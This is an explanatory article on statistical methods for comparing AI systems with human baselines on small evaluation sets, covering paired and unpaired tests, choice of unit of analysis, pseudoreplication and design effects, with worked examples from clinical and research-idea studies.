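# Comparing an AI system with human baselines on small evaluation sets: paired t-tests, Fisher's exact test and what significance can show

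## Items, raters, pairing and what a significance test asks

Researchers compare an AI system with people by giving both the same kind of task and comparing their scores. The people's scores form the human baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for judging how close AI systems come to human ability, proposes that a large sample of people do the tasks under the same conditions as the system, including the same instructions, response format and access to tools. In practice, studies are less strict. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports on models that work with both images and text. Only 49 of the reports included a human baseline, and only one of those gave a time limit for participants.

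Expert time is expensive, so many comparisons use only a few dozen questions and two or three graders. How much researchers can conclude from a p-value in such a comparison depends on which test they ran and what they counted as one observation.

### Twenty questions and three raters

Suppose a system and a doctor each answer the same 20 medical questions, and three specialists grade every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing who wrote it. Each question is an item, though an item can also be a patient case or a task. Each specialist is a rater, and some studies use a language model as a rater instead. The doctor's scores are the human baseline.

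The system and the doctor both answered question 7, so their scores on it can be matched. Data matched item by item in this way are paired. Scores from independent groups can't be matched like this, as would happen if the doctor had answered 20 other questions, or if a study gave AI help to one set of beginners and none to another.

The study produces 120 ratings, from 20 items with two answers each and three raters per answer. These amount to far fewer than 120 independent observations. If the doctor gets question 7 badly wrong, all three raters will probably mark the answer down, and their three low marks reflect a single mistake. The unit of analysis is whatever the researchers count as one independent observation, and in this design it should usually be the item. The researchers can then average the three marks for each answer and subtract the doctor's average from the system's on each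 item, which gives 20 differences.

Pseudoreplication is biologists' term for counting dependent observations as independent. It inflates the sample size and, as *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* (2026) warns, produces more false positives. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in a further 36%, which gave too little detail to be sure. AI researchers face the same problem when they draw several answers from a model to one question and count each answer separately. Citing work by Evan Miller, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that the correct standard error, the usual measure of how far an average may be off, can be more than three times the one calculated as if the answers were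 independent.

Averaging over raters leaves open whether the unit of analysis should be the item or the doctor. *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research* bases the choice on what a scientist wants to draw conclusions about in the wider population. Twenty items can support a conclusion about how this system and this doctor would do on more questions of the same sort. For a conclusion about doctors in general, the sample size is one, even if the study adds 200 more questions.

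### What the p-value measures

Suppose the system averages 4.1 and the doctor 3.8. The 20 questions are a sample from all the questions the researchers could have asked, and another 20 would have given a somewhat different gap. A significance test compares the observed gap with that variation. It starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the system and the doctor would score equally well on average over all questions of this kind.

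The p-value is then the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and the rest of the statistical model hold. This is close to the American Statistical Association's informal definition in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016). In the example, a p-value of 0.13 would mean that if the two sides were equally good, about 13 in every 100 studies of this size would still show a gap of 0.3 or more. A two-sided test counts gaps in either direction, which makes it harder to pass and therefore a good default for anyone testing their own system. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less.

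A false positive is a significant result when no difference exists. With a cut-off of 0.05, a valid test gives false positives in at most 5% of such studies over the long run. Power is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists, and it is low for small evaluation sets. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated power for paired right-or-wrong outcomes. For a true gap of 25 percentage points, the exact McNemar test needed about 49 pairs on average to reach 80% power, and with 29 pairs its power was only 50%. They averaged these figures over a range of settings and warn against planning a study from them, but the figures are a useful rough guide. Many comparisons have fewer than 29 items, so they could easily miss even a gap this large.

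A confidence interval gives the range of differences that the data do not rule out at the chosen cut-off. In the example, a p-value of 0.13 goes with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the doctor could be slightly better or the system could be better by most of a grade. If researchers repeated the study many times and the assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference, but this does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% probability of containing it.

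People often misread p-values. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found widespread errors in every group, including statisticians and teachers of methodology. The most tempting error is to treat the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, so that 0.13 would mean an 87% chance that the system is better. The p-value is calculated by assuming the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the probability of that hypothesis. Teaching material can also mislead. The Cambridge course notes *Statistical significance for practical experiments* describe significance at the 1% level as a less than 1% chance that "we have fooled ourselves", which a reader could easily take for the chance that a significant finding is wrong.

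A p-value also does not measure the size or importance of a difference. A trivial difference becomes significant with enough items, and a large one can fail to reach significance with few. Missing a large difference does more harm in comparisons with people, because "no significant difference from the doctors" sounds like parity. With 20 items, that result may only reflect low power. A claim of parity needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin the researchers fixed in advance.

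Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value depends on all the assumptions behind its calculation, including those about units and pairing as well as the null hypothesis. If researchers treat 120 ratings as independent observations when they are not, a tiny p-value may reflect that false assumption and have little to do with the system.

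### Two choices, four tests

Which test fits a study depends on the type of outcome, either a rating on a scale or a right-or-wrong score, and on the design, either paired data or independent groups. Each combination has its own standard test. People often conflate the two features, but researchers can change the outcome type after collecting the data, for instance by dividing a 1-to-5 scale into acceptable and unacceptable answers, while the design is fixed by then.

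| Outcome | Paired: both sides answered the same items | Independent: different items or different people |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Paired t-test | Welch's t-test |
| Right or wrong | Exact McNemar test | Fisher's exact test |

The paired t-test is used to test whether the mean of the item-by-item differences is zero. Welch's t-test compares the means of two separate groups and, unlike the older two-sample t-test, does not assume that scores are equally spread out in both. Fisher's exact test compares the share of successes in two independent groups, using the exact probabilities of the possible tables of successes and failures. The exact McNemar test uses only the discordant pairs, which are the items that one side got right and the other got wrong.

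The right-or-wrong row follows ordinary medical advice, as in *Choosing statistical test*. For language systems, Dror and Reichart (2018), in *Recommended Statistical Significance Tests for NLP Tasks*, likewise say to use the paired version of a test whenever two algorithms run on the same dataset. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, has both paired cells in one study. Its researchers compared their model with Llama 3.1 8B, using the exact McNemar test where each prediction was correct or incorrect and paired t-tests where each sentence received a continuous score. (Some of their right-or-wrong outcomes were single tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word. Tokens from one sentence are unlikely to be fully independent, so the question of the unit comes back even with the right test.)

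The exact McNemar test is disputed. Fagerland and colleagues advise against it because it is too cautious. In their calculations for 10 to 30 pairs, its false-positive rate averaged 0.9% and never exceeded 2.8%, although the cut-off allowed 5%. They prefer a variant called the mid-p test, which gives somewhat smaller p-values. In one of their examples, doctors checked 21 children for an airway problem before and after a stem cell transplant, and the number affected rose from two to eight. The exact test gives p = 0.070 and the mid-p test gives p = 0.039. However, the exact test guarantees a false-positive rate within the cut-off, which matters when a small study is used to support a claim. The mid-p test has no such guarantee, though its rate stayed within the cut-off in all 9,595 scenarios Fagerland and colleagues tried.

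### Where the tests came from

William Sealy Gosset, who published as "Student", introduced the t-test in *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908) for series of experiments too short for the usual normal-curve tables. His first illustration was a paired comparison of two forms of a sleeping drug in ten patients. Fisher's exact test goes back to the tea-tasting experiment in Ronald Fisher's 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, in a chapter also published as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956). A woman says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She gets eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to pick out the two sets. There are 70 ways to choose four cups from eight, so a person with no such ability would get everything right once in 70 trials, well below 5%. With three cups of each kind, a perfect score would come up by luck once in 20 trials,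 and Fisher judged that experiment useless for anyone who meant to ignore results that likely. He also wrote that an experiment can disprove the null hypothesis but never prove it. McNemar's test comes from the psychologist Quinn McNemar, whose *Note on the sampling error of the difference between correlated proportions* (1947) gave formulas for comparing two correlated percentages, such as two that come from the same people. The exact version, which suits small samples, replaces his approximation with the probabilities of a series of fair coin tosses.

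Student's sleep data show how much pairing can matter. His patients gained an average of 0.75 hours of sleep with one drug and 2.33 with the other, but the gains varied widely between patients, with standard deviations of 1.70 and 1.90 hours. The difference between the two drugs for each patient varied less, with a standard deviation of 1.17 hours, which Student attributed to the same patient reacting similarly to both drugs. A modern paired t-test on his figures gives p = 0.003. Welch's t-test, which treats the same twenty numbers as coming from two separate groups of ten patients, gives p = 0.08.

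### When the outcome alone decides

A common mistake is to choose the test by the type of outcome and overlook the study design. Researchers with a small sample of right and wrong answers often enter the two totals into Fisher's exact test because it is designed for small samples of successes and failures. But it is the wrong test if the AI system and the humans answered the same items. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, gives the example of 36 patients who each had both a CT scan and an MRI scan of the heart. Because the same patients had both scans, the guide rules out Fisher's test and the chi-squared test (its large-sample relative) and uses McNemar's test.

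Using Fisher's test on paired answers can hide a difference or make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the raters now mark each answer to the 20 questions right or wrong, and the system gets 16 right and the doctor 10. Fisher's test gives p = 0.096, regardless of how many questions both got right. If the system got all of the doctor's ten right and six more, every disagreement favours the system, and the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.031. If instead the system alone was right on ten questions and the doctor alone on four, the totals are the same, but the exact McNemar test gives p = 0.18.

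Hiding a difference is probably the more common outcome, since questions that are hard for one side tend to be hard for the other. Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, measured the correlation between the results of two language-processing programs on a shared test set. It was between 0.29 and 0.53 in nine of ten comparisons and close to zero in the tenth. In one comparison from these experiments, a chi-squared test gave a p-value between 0.10 and 0.20, while a randomization test that kept the pairing gave one below 0.04. However, the two programs had learned from the same training data. A person and an AI system may find different questions hard, in which case pairing will do less to reveal a difference.

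Researchers sometimes have to treat paired answers as independent because only the total scores are public. Chandrahas did this when he reanalysed the published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and he expects that a paired analysis could only have lowered that count. When a paper on a small human comparison reports only the two totals, readers can run Fisher's test on them, but the exact McNemar test needs the number of items that each side alone got right.

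## The paired t-test on graded answers to fifty clinical questions

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Radiologists’ Support*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 50 yes-or-no questions about breast cancer to nine language models and nine radiologists. Twenty-four questions were about imaging and 26 were about diagnosis and treatment, and the correct answers came from published guidelines. The radiologists were divided into three groups of three: residents with one to five years of experience, fellows with five to ten, and attending physicians with more than ten. Each radiologist had 30 minutes and no reference material. The highest-scoring model, ChatGPT-4o, averaged 2.92 out of 3 and the attending physicians averaged 2.64, a difference with an adjusted p-value of 0.03.

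A score of 2.92 out of 3 is the average number of correct answers per question. Each model answered every question three times, and each group of three physicians also gave three answers, one per physician. An answer earned one point if it agreed with the guidelines. Jiang and colleagues added up the points for each question and averaged the totals over the 50 questions, so a mean of 2.92 corresponds to 146 correct answers out of 150, and 2.64 corresponds to 132. If a model's answer was still ambiguous after a second prompt, two senior physicians decided whether it meant yes or no.

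Both sides answered the same questions, so the data are paired, but Jiang and colleagues used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is meant for independent groups. It ranks all the scores together and tests whether one side's ranks are higher than chance would explain. They adjusted the p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Some adjustment was necessary with nine models and three groups of physicians, but many researchers skip it. P-values were corrected in only 18.3% of the radiology studies reviewed in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, although a third of them involved three or more readers.

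The rank-sum test also does not compare means. Ernie Bot 3.5 averaged 2.00, 0.64 behind the attending physicians. That gap is more than twice ChatGPT-4o's lead of 0.28, but its adjusted p-value was 0.08. Welch's t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives about 0.003 before any correction. Most of Ernie Bot's deficit came from questions that it got wrong all three times, of which the published figures allow between 11 and 13. A rank test counts a score of 0 as lower than a 3 but ignores the size of the difference.

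### From ratings to a t statistic

Suppose three raters grade each answer on a 10-point scale. For question 1, they give the system 6, 7 and 8 and the doctor 4, 5 and 6. The averages are 7 and 5, so the difference d is 2. Subtracting the scores rater by rater and then averaging gives the same number, so a rater who scores everything a point too low doesn't change d, provided the same raters grade both answers. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* describes this kind of averaging, with three physicians scoring each answer, but it compared only models.

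Ten questions might give these averages:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Doctor | 5 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Difference d | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

From here on the test uses only the bottom row. Its formula is

t = mean(d) / (sd(d) / √n)

where n is the number of items and sd(d) is the standard deviation of the differences. The ten differences add up to 12, so their mean is 1.2. Their squared distances from that mean add up to 15.6. Dividing by n − 1 = 9 gives a variance of 1.73, and the square root of that is a standard deviation of 1.32. The standard error of the mean is 1.32/√10 = 0.416, and t = 1.2/0.416 = 2.88.

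If the true mean difference is zero, t follows a known curve with n − 1 = 9 degrees of freedom, because the ten distances from the mean must add up to zero and any nine determine the tenth. The curve has fatter tails than the normal curve, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from so few numbers. A value of 2.88 or more in either direction has a probability of about 0.018. The normal curve would give 0.004, which is much too small for ten items. The 95% confidence interval is 1.2 ± 2.26 × 0.416, or 0.26 to 2.14 points, so the data are compatible with either a trivial or a large advantage for the system.

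### How pairing removes item difficulty

Question 10 was hard for both sides, which scored 4 and 3, and question 3 was easy for both. Subtraction cancels whatever makes a question hard or easy for everyone. The variance of the differences shows by how much:

variance of d = variance of system + variance of doctor − 2 × covariance

The covariance measures how much the two sides' scores rise and fall together. In the example, the variances are 2.40 and 3.33 and the covariance is 2.00, so the variance of d is 5.73 − 4.00 = 1.73, as before. An unpaired test leaves out the covariance and uses 5.73. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that an unpaired test counts the variation between easy and hard tasks twice. Welch's test on the same twenty scores gives t = 1.58 and p = 0.13.

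Real ratings can show an effect of similar size. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), dropping the pairing from an analysis of human ratings of English-to-German machine translations raised the variance of the estimated difference by 128% on average, and raised it in every comparison on that dataset. An unpaired study would have needed more than twice as many items for the same precision. Pairing requires nothing extra once both sides have answered the same items, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out, but it improves precision only if the covariance between their scores is positive. If the system does badly where the doctor does well, the covariance is negative and the paired standard error is larger than the unpaired one. The paired standard error is still the right one to use, because the difference in scores does vary that much from question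 to question.

The breast-cancer study's published figures are detailed enough to work out most of what pairing would change. ChatGPT-4o lost four points in total, and its standard deviation of 0.40 is possible only if it lost two points on each of two questions. This matches the consistency scores, which imply that it gave mixed answers to exactly two questions. The attending physicians lost 18 points, spread over 13 or 14 questions, but the published figures don't include their scores on the two questions where ChatGPT-4o lost points.

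If the physicians got both entirely right, the standard deviation of the differences is 0.81, which gives t = 2.45 and p = 0.018. If they did as badly on those two as the figures allow, the standard deviation is 0.50, which gives t = 3.99 and p = 0.0002. Welch's test, which ignores the pairing, gives p = 0.012, so pairing could have weakened the evidence slightly or strengthened it a great deal. All these p-values still need some correction for multiple comparisons, because ChatGPT-4o was the best of nine models. They also apply only to these three attending physicians.

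### Two studies with real grades

Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, also used 50 questions, with a design closer to the worked example. Radiation oncologists at European hospitals wrote down questions that came up in their daily work, and the researchers drew 50 at random. Three senior specialists and a medical version of the open model Llama 3 answered each one. The physician who had submitted the question then graded the four answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. For each question, the researchers compared the average of the three specialists' grades with the model's grade, using the paired Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The specialists averaged 3.63 and the model 3.38, with p = 0.26.

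For each question, the human score is the average of the grades for three specialists' answers, and each grade in the main analysis comes from a single rater. A second physician also graded every answer, and a separate analysis of those grades gave similar results. Averaging can hide differences between the specialists, one of whom scored significantly higher than the model. The model's answer was rated below all three specialists' answers on nine questions and above all three on two. Dennstädt and colleagues conclude that the model answers such questions "similarly well" as experts, but a p-value of 0.26 doesn't establish that, and they ran no equivalence test.

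*AI in the Hot Seat* (Cicek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used far more raters and far fewer items. Seven language models and five early-career cardiologists responded in writing to 12 simulated emergencies during a heart procedure. Thirty experienced cardiologists, who believed they were comparing twelve trainees, graded every response from 0 to 10. ChatGPT averaged 87.4 out of 120 and the five doctors averaged 80.7. The difference was barely significant, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 13.36.

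The unit in this analysis is the rater. Cicek and colleagues added up each rater's marks over the 12 scenarios, which left 30 totals per contestant, and the standard errors they report match a sample size of 30. They compared the totals with a mixed-effects model, a regression that here treats the raters as a sample from a larger population of raters. The result supports a conclusion about how other experienced cardiologists would grade these same 12 sets of responses, but not about how ChatGPT would do in other emergencies, which is presumably what a hospital would want to know. To test that, the researchers would average the 30 raters' marks within each scenario and run the paired t-test on the 12 differences, with 11 degrees of freedom. Having 30 raters makes each average more precise but doesn't increase the number of scenarios.

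The doctors' scores also differed from one another much more than their average differed from ChatGPT's. One doctor scored 68.4 and another 98.5, 11 points above ChatGPT.

### What the paired t-test assumes

The t-test requires independent items, but the 12 emergency scenarios all involve the same imaginary patient, a 55-year-old with one type of heart attack. A model that misjudges this condition will probably lose marks in several scenarios at once, which the test doesn't account for. If a study has several questions on each of several patients, researchers can average the differences within each patient and run the test on those averages, with the number of patients as the sample size.

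The paired t-test requires the mean difference to be roughly normally distributed, not the ratings themselves. Averaging brings the mean difference closer to normal even when the individual differences are not, but it may not do so enough with ten items and one extreme difference. The breast-cancer scores are an awkward case because ChatGPT-4o and the attending physicians both had full marks on most questions, so most differences are zero and a few are larger. A sign test, which uses only which side did better on each question, is a useful check. It gives p = 0.022 or less however the two sides' scores are matched by question, so the t-test's conclusion does not depend on the shape of the data.

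A harder problem is that grades are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no guaranteed spacing. Suppose the system gets 3 and 3 on two questions and the doctor gets 1 and 5. Both average 3, but if the step from 4 to 5 is worth twice as much as the other steps, the doctor is ahead. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, describe a nearly century-long dispute over this. By their account, researchers largely agree that a single ordinal question should not be analysed as if its grades were evenly spaced numbers, but they disagree about scores averaged over several questions. Researchers are less strict in practice. In a sample of 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso counted 54 paired t-tests on ordinal data.

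They recommend ordinal regression, which estimates the boundaries between grades instead of assuming equal steps. A version with random effects can account for variation among both raters and items. With a few dozen items, though, there is little data for estimating all those boundaries. Researchers who keep the t-test can at least recode the scale with uneven steps and check whether the conclusion holds.

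Ceiling effects arise when many answers get the top mark, so the scale can't separate good answers from excellent ones. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated 50 pairs of scores with equal true means and then capped the scale. When the two sides' true scores were equally spread out, the t-test's false-positive rate stayed near 5%. When one side's true scores were 1.5 times as spread out as the other's, the rate rose to 9.7% with a tenth of the less variable side's scores at the ceiling, and to 23.4% with three tenths. The cap lowers the mean more on the side with the wider spread, so the t-test correctly detects a gap in the recorded scores that does not exist in the true ones. More data makes this worse, and the 23.4% rate rose to 46% with 100 pairs.

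A ceiling can also hide a real difference. In Wang and Li's simulations, when the spreads were equal and the true gap was half a standard deviation, the recorded gap was 14% to 38% too small. They correct for this with a Tobit model, which treats a top mark as "at least this good". Whether a study needs one depends on whether answers with the top mark can still differ in quality. In the breast-cancer study, three correct answers out of three may fully describe performance on a question, whereas two essays that both get 5 out of 5 could still differ a good deal.

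### Signs, ranks and permutations

The reader can also run three other paired tests by hand on the ten differences from the worked example. Each test assumes that if the two sides are equally good, every difference was as likely to be negative as positive. Two of the differences are zero, which leaves eight whose signs could form 2⁸ = 256 equally likely patterns.

The sign test uses only the direction of each difference. Seven of the eight differences favour the system. Nine of the 256 possible sign patterns have seven or eight plus signs, and doubling for a two-sided test gives p = 18/256 = 0.070. The result is no longer significant because the test ignores the size of the differences, so each of the system's three-point wins counts the same as the doctor's single one-point win.

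The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences, as ranks. The four differences of size 1 share the rank 2.5, the two of size 2 share 5.5, and the two of size 3 share 7.5. The doctor's only win has rank 2.5. Five patterns give the doctor a rank total that low: the one with no minus signs, and the four with a single minus sign on a difference of size 1. The p-value is 10/256 = 0.039. (Many programs switch to an approximation when there are ties or zeros, and report about 0.03.)

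A permutation test keeps the differences as they are. The same five patterns give a total at least as large as the observed 12, so p is again 0.039. The next lower p-value this test could have produced is 2/256 = 0.008. The t-test's p-value of 0.018 can fall between these two values because it comes from a smooth curve, while whole-number differences on ten items allow only a few possible results.

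The same data give p-values of 0.018, 0.039, 0.039 or 0.070, depending on the test. That is a good reason to name the test before collecting the data, since a researcher who runs all four and reports the smallest p-value will get false positives more often than the cut-off rate.

Many researchers choose the signed-rank test because their grades are ordinal, but Syiem and Velloso point out that the test still makes an assumption about the spacing between grades, because it subtracts one grade from another before ranking the differences. It therefore treats a move from 1 to 3 as larger than a move from 4 to 5. It also assumes that the differences would be spread symmetrically around zero if the two sides were equal. The sign test on single grades avoids both assumptions, but it often misses differences that the other tests would find.

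### Arawjo's simulations

Ten made-up differences can't show which test works best in general. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested the options on simulated evaluation sets of up to 100 items, where the true difference is known and each method's errors can be counted. For ratings, Arawjo used 14 distributions of continuous scores between 0 and 1 and 13 distributions of 1-to-5 grades. Some were well-behaved, and others were deliberately difficult, with grades bunched at one end of the scale or split between the two ends. Arawjo combined each distribution with seven levels of measurement noise and with true differences of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations, and ran each combination 300 times.

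Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results. To estimate the false-positive rate, Arawjo randomly swapped the two systems' scores on each item, which removes any true difference. The real data included continuous scores but no 1-to-5 grades, because Arawjo struggled to find large benchmarks that used them.

The p-value tests covered 20 to 100 items. For the simulated ratings, the overall results at a cut-off of 5% were:

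| Test | False positives, 1-to-5 grades | Power, 1-to-5 grades | False positives, continuous | Power, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 4.7% | 49% | 4.9% | 54% |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 4.1% | 47% | 4.8% | 54% |
| Permutation | 2.7% | 43% | 4.8% | 54% |
| Sign test | 2.5% | 41% | 3.2% | 44% |
| Bootstrap | 5.7% | 52% | 6.6% | 58% |

The t-test did well, even on five-point grades and with only 20 items, where its false-positive rate was 4.9%. Its highest rate for any combination was 9%, on 1-to-5 grades, but with 300 runs per combination and hundreds of combinations, a perfectly calibrated test would probably produce a similar rate somewhere by chance. The permutation test was more conservative on 1-to-5 grades, probably because coarse grades allow few distinct totals, as in the ten-item example.

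Arawjo recommends the signed-rank test for ratings because it is slightly more cautious in small samples, does not assume normality and is already familiar to researchers. However, there is little reason to abandon the t-test, which had 73% power on the real continuous scores against 70% for the signed-rank test, with nearly the same rate of false positives. The t-test also tests the mean difference, which most papers report.

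Even the best-behaved tests detected only about half of the true differences, averaged over differences of 0.2 and 0.4 standard deviations and over all the sample sizes. A small study may well miss a real difference of this size.

Arawjo tested confidence intervals on sets as small as 15 items and strongly advises against using the bootstrap below 100. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the observed items, with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting means as the interval. With 15 items graded from 1 to 5, these intervals contained the true difference 91.3% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The figure was 89.3% for a "bias-corrected" variant and 94.2% for the ordinary t interval. The plain bootstrap interval is too narrow because it doesn't account for uncertainty in the standard deviation, as the t curve's fatter tails do. On the ten-item example, it would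 run from roughly 0.4 to 2.0, compared with 0.26 to 2.14 from the t-test. The shortfall in coverage is much larger for right-or-wrong outcomes than for ratings, where it is modest and nearly gone by 100 items (94.6% coverage).

On 1-to-5 grades, the t interval contained the true difference only 74% of the time in its worst combination of shape and sample size. For continuous scores, Arawjo recommends a t interval computed after stretching the ends of the scale, and for 1-to-5 grades, a Bayesian interval. Each contained the true difference at least 86% of the time in every simulated combination for its type of score. Arawjo's software library, evalstats, applies these choices automatically. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the ten-item example or the 12 cardiac emergencies.

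## Research ideas by models and by researchers, and what counts as one observation

The doctors and models in the previous section answered the same questions. Research ideas can't be paired this way, because two researchers who start from the same topic will propose different projects. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared proposals by researchers with those by a language model. They analysed the same reviews three times, counting first each review, then each idea, then each reviewer as one observation.

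### The 2024 study

The 49 idea writers worked in natural language processing, and most were PhD students. Each chose one of seven topics, such as coding, factuality or bias, and had ten days to write a proposal for a new way of prompting language models. The study included an AI proposal on the same topic for every human proposal, so both sets had the same mix of topics.

The AI proposals came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a June 2024 model that newer ones have overtaken. The agent generated 4,000 short ideas per topic. Only about 200 of these were not near-duplicates, and the agent ranked them by comparing them in pairs. Si picked a second set of 49 from the agent's ideas by hand, which the study calls the reranked ideas.

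A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide who had written them, and Si checked that the human proposals had kept their content. In a small test, experts then distinguished AI ideas from human ones no better than chance. Seventy-nine reviewers wrote 298 reviews, scoring each proposal from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality. Each reviewer reviewed two to seven ideas, including at least one by a human and one by the AI, and each idea got two to four reviews.

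The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The three analyses of that difference were:

| Unit | Observations | Test | Paired? | AI lead in novelty | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 119 human, 109 AI | Welch's t-test | No | 0.80 | below 0.01 |
| Idea | 49 human, 49 AI | Welch's t-test | No | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Reviewer | 70 reviewers | One-sample t-test on differences | Yes, by reviewer | 0.94 | below 0.01 |

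For the analysis by idea, the researchers first averaged the two to four scores that each idea received. For the analysis by reviewer, they subtracted each reviewer's average score for human ideas from that reviewer's average for AI ideas, and tested whether the mean of these differences was zero. This is a paired t-test in which each pair is one reviewer's two averages. It removes the effect of some reviewers being more lenient than others, but the two averages still come from different ideas.

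Matching the sets by topic doesn't pair the individual ideas. Each set had 11 ideas on factuality, for example, and nothing determines which human idea belongs with which AI idea.

Readers can check the analysis by idea from the published standard deviations, 1.26 for the human ideas and 1.39 for the AI ideas. The standard error is √(1.26²/49 + 1.39²/49) = 0.268, so t = 0.76/0.268 = 2.84 and p is about 0.0056. The reported p-value is 0.03, about five times as large, because Si and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, and the review form had five scores. But they compared two sets of AI ideas with the human ideas on each score, and correcting for all ten comparisons would give about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The reranked AI ideas, which averaged 5.78, differ significantly from the human ideas with either correction.

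(The p-values by reviewer look uncorrected, although the paper describes them as corrected. One of them is 0.74, for a difference of −0.08 points. A fifth of that is 0.15, much too low for so small a gap among 65 reviewers. The novelty result would survive the correction.)

Whether the difference in excitement scores was significant depended on whether each review or each idea counted as one observation. The AI ideas scored about 0.6 points higher in both unpaired analyses, but the corrected p-value was 0.04 by review and 0.08 by idea.

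### What each unit generalises to

When each idea counts as one observation, the result applies to further ideas from the same sources. Each human idea had a different writer, so the result extends to other researchers of this kind working under these conditions. Thirty-seven of the 49 writers came up with their idea for the study, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of all their past ideas, so the human baseline is closer to their ordinary work than to their best. All 49 AI ideas came from one agent, so the result extends to more ideas from that agent but not to other models.

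When the reviewer is the unit, the result applies to other reviewers judging these same ideas, as with the 30 cardiologists who graded the simulated emergencies. The reviewers also weren't quite independent. If four of them scored the same unusually good AI idea, that idea raised all four differences.

It is hard to say what population the analysis by review generalizes to. The analysis would be right if each review came from a new reviewer reading a new idea, but 79 people wrote these reviews about roughly 130 ideas. Si and colleagues acknowledged this problem and added the other two analyses because of it.

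*Measuring the Gap* takes a different approach to the AI side.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) compares the whole distribution of model-written ideas with the ideas in published papers. This can reveal whether a model repeats its ideas, which a difference between two averages does not show.

### Thirty numbers from ten items

Counting every rating as a separate observation inflates significance. The worked example in the previous section had ten differences (2, 1, 0, 3, −1, 2, 1, 3, 0 and 1), which gave t = 2.88 and p = 0.018. Suppose the three raters agreed fully, so that each produced these same ten differences, and a researcher enters all thirty numbers into the test.

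The mean is still 1.2. The squared distances from it now add up to 3 × 15.6 = 46.8, and dividing by 29 gives a variance of 1.61 and a standard deviation of 1.27. That is close to the earlier 1.32, but the researcher now divides it by √30 instead of √10, so the standard error falls from 0.416 to 0.232. As a result, t rises to 5.17, p drops to about 0.00002, and the 95% confidence interval shrinks from 0.26–2.14 to 0.73–1.67.

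Nothing in the data justifies the extra precision, because the second and third raters only repeated the first one's marks.

Lazic gives a more extreme example, in which two rats are measured ten times each. A test of whether the rats come from a population with a mean of 50 gives p = 0.00000027 if all twenty measurements count as separate observations, and p = 0.287 if each rat counts as one.

### The design effect

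Raters rarely agree fully, so the inflation is usually smaller than in the example. Its size depends on the number of ratings per item, m, and on the correlation between ratings of the same item, ρ. If each rating has variance σ², the variance of an item's average is

σ²/m × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the ratings were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m. The factor in brackets, called the design effect, comes from the covariances. The variance of the sum of m ratings consists of m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ², and dividing it by m² gives the formula. In a paired study, the "ratings" are each rater's differences between the two sides.

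The effective sample size is the number of ratings divided by the design effect. If three raters agree fully, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 3, so thirty ratings have an effective sample size of ten. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2 and the effective sample size is fifteen. Even a weak correlation matters when there are many ratings per item. According to *Unit of analysis issues in laboratory-based research*, a correlation of 0.1 among twenty observations gives a design effect of 2.9. In a large sample, a test at the nominal 5% level that ignores a design effect of 3 has a false positive rate of about 26%.

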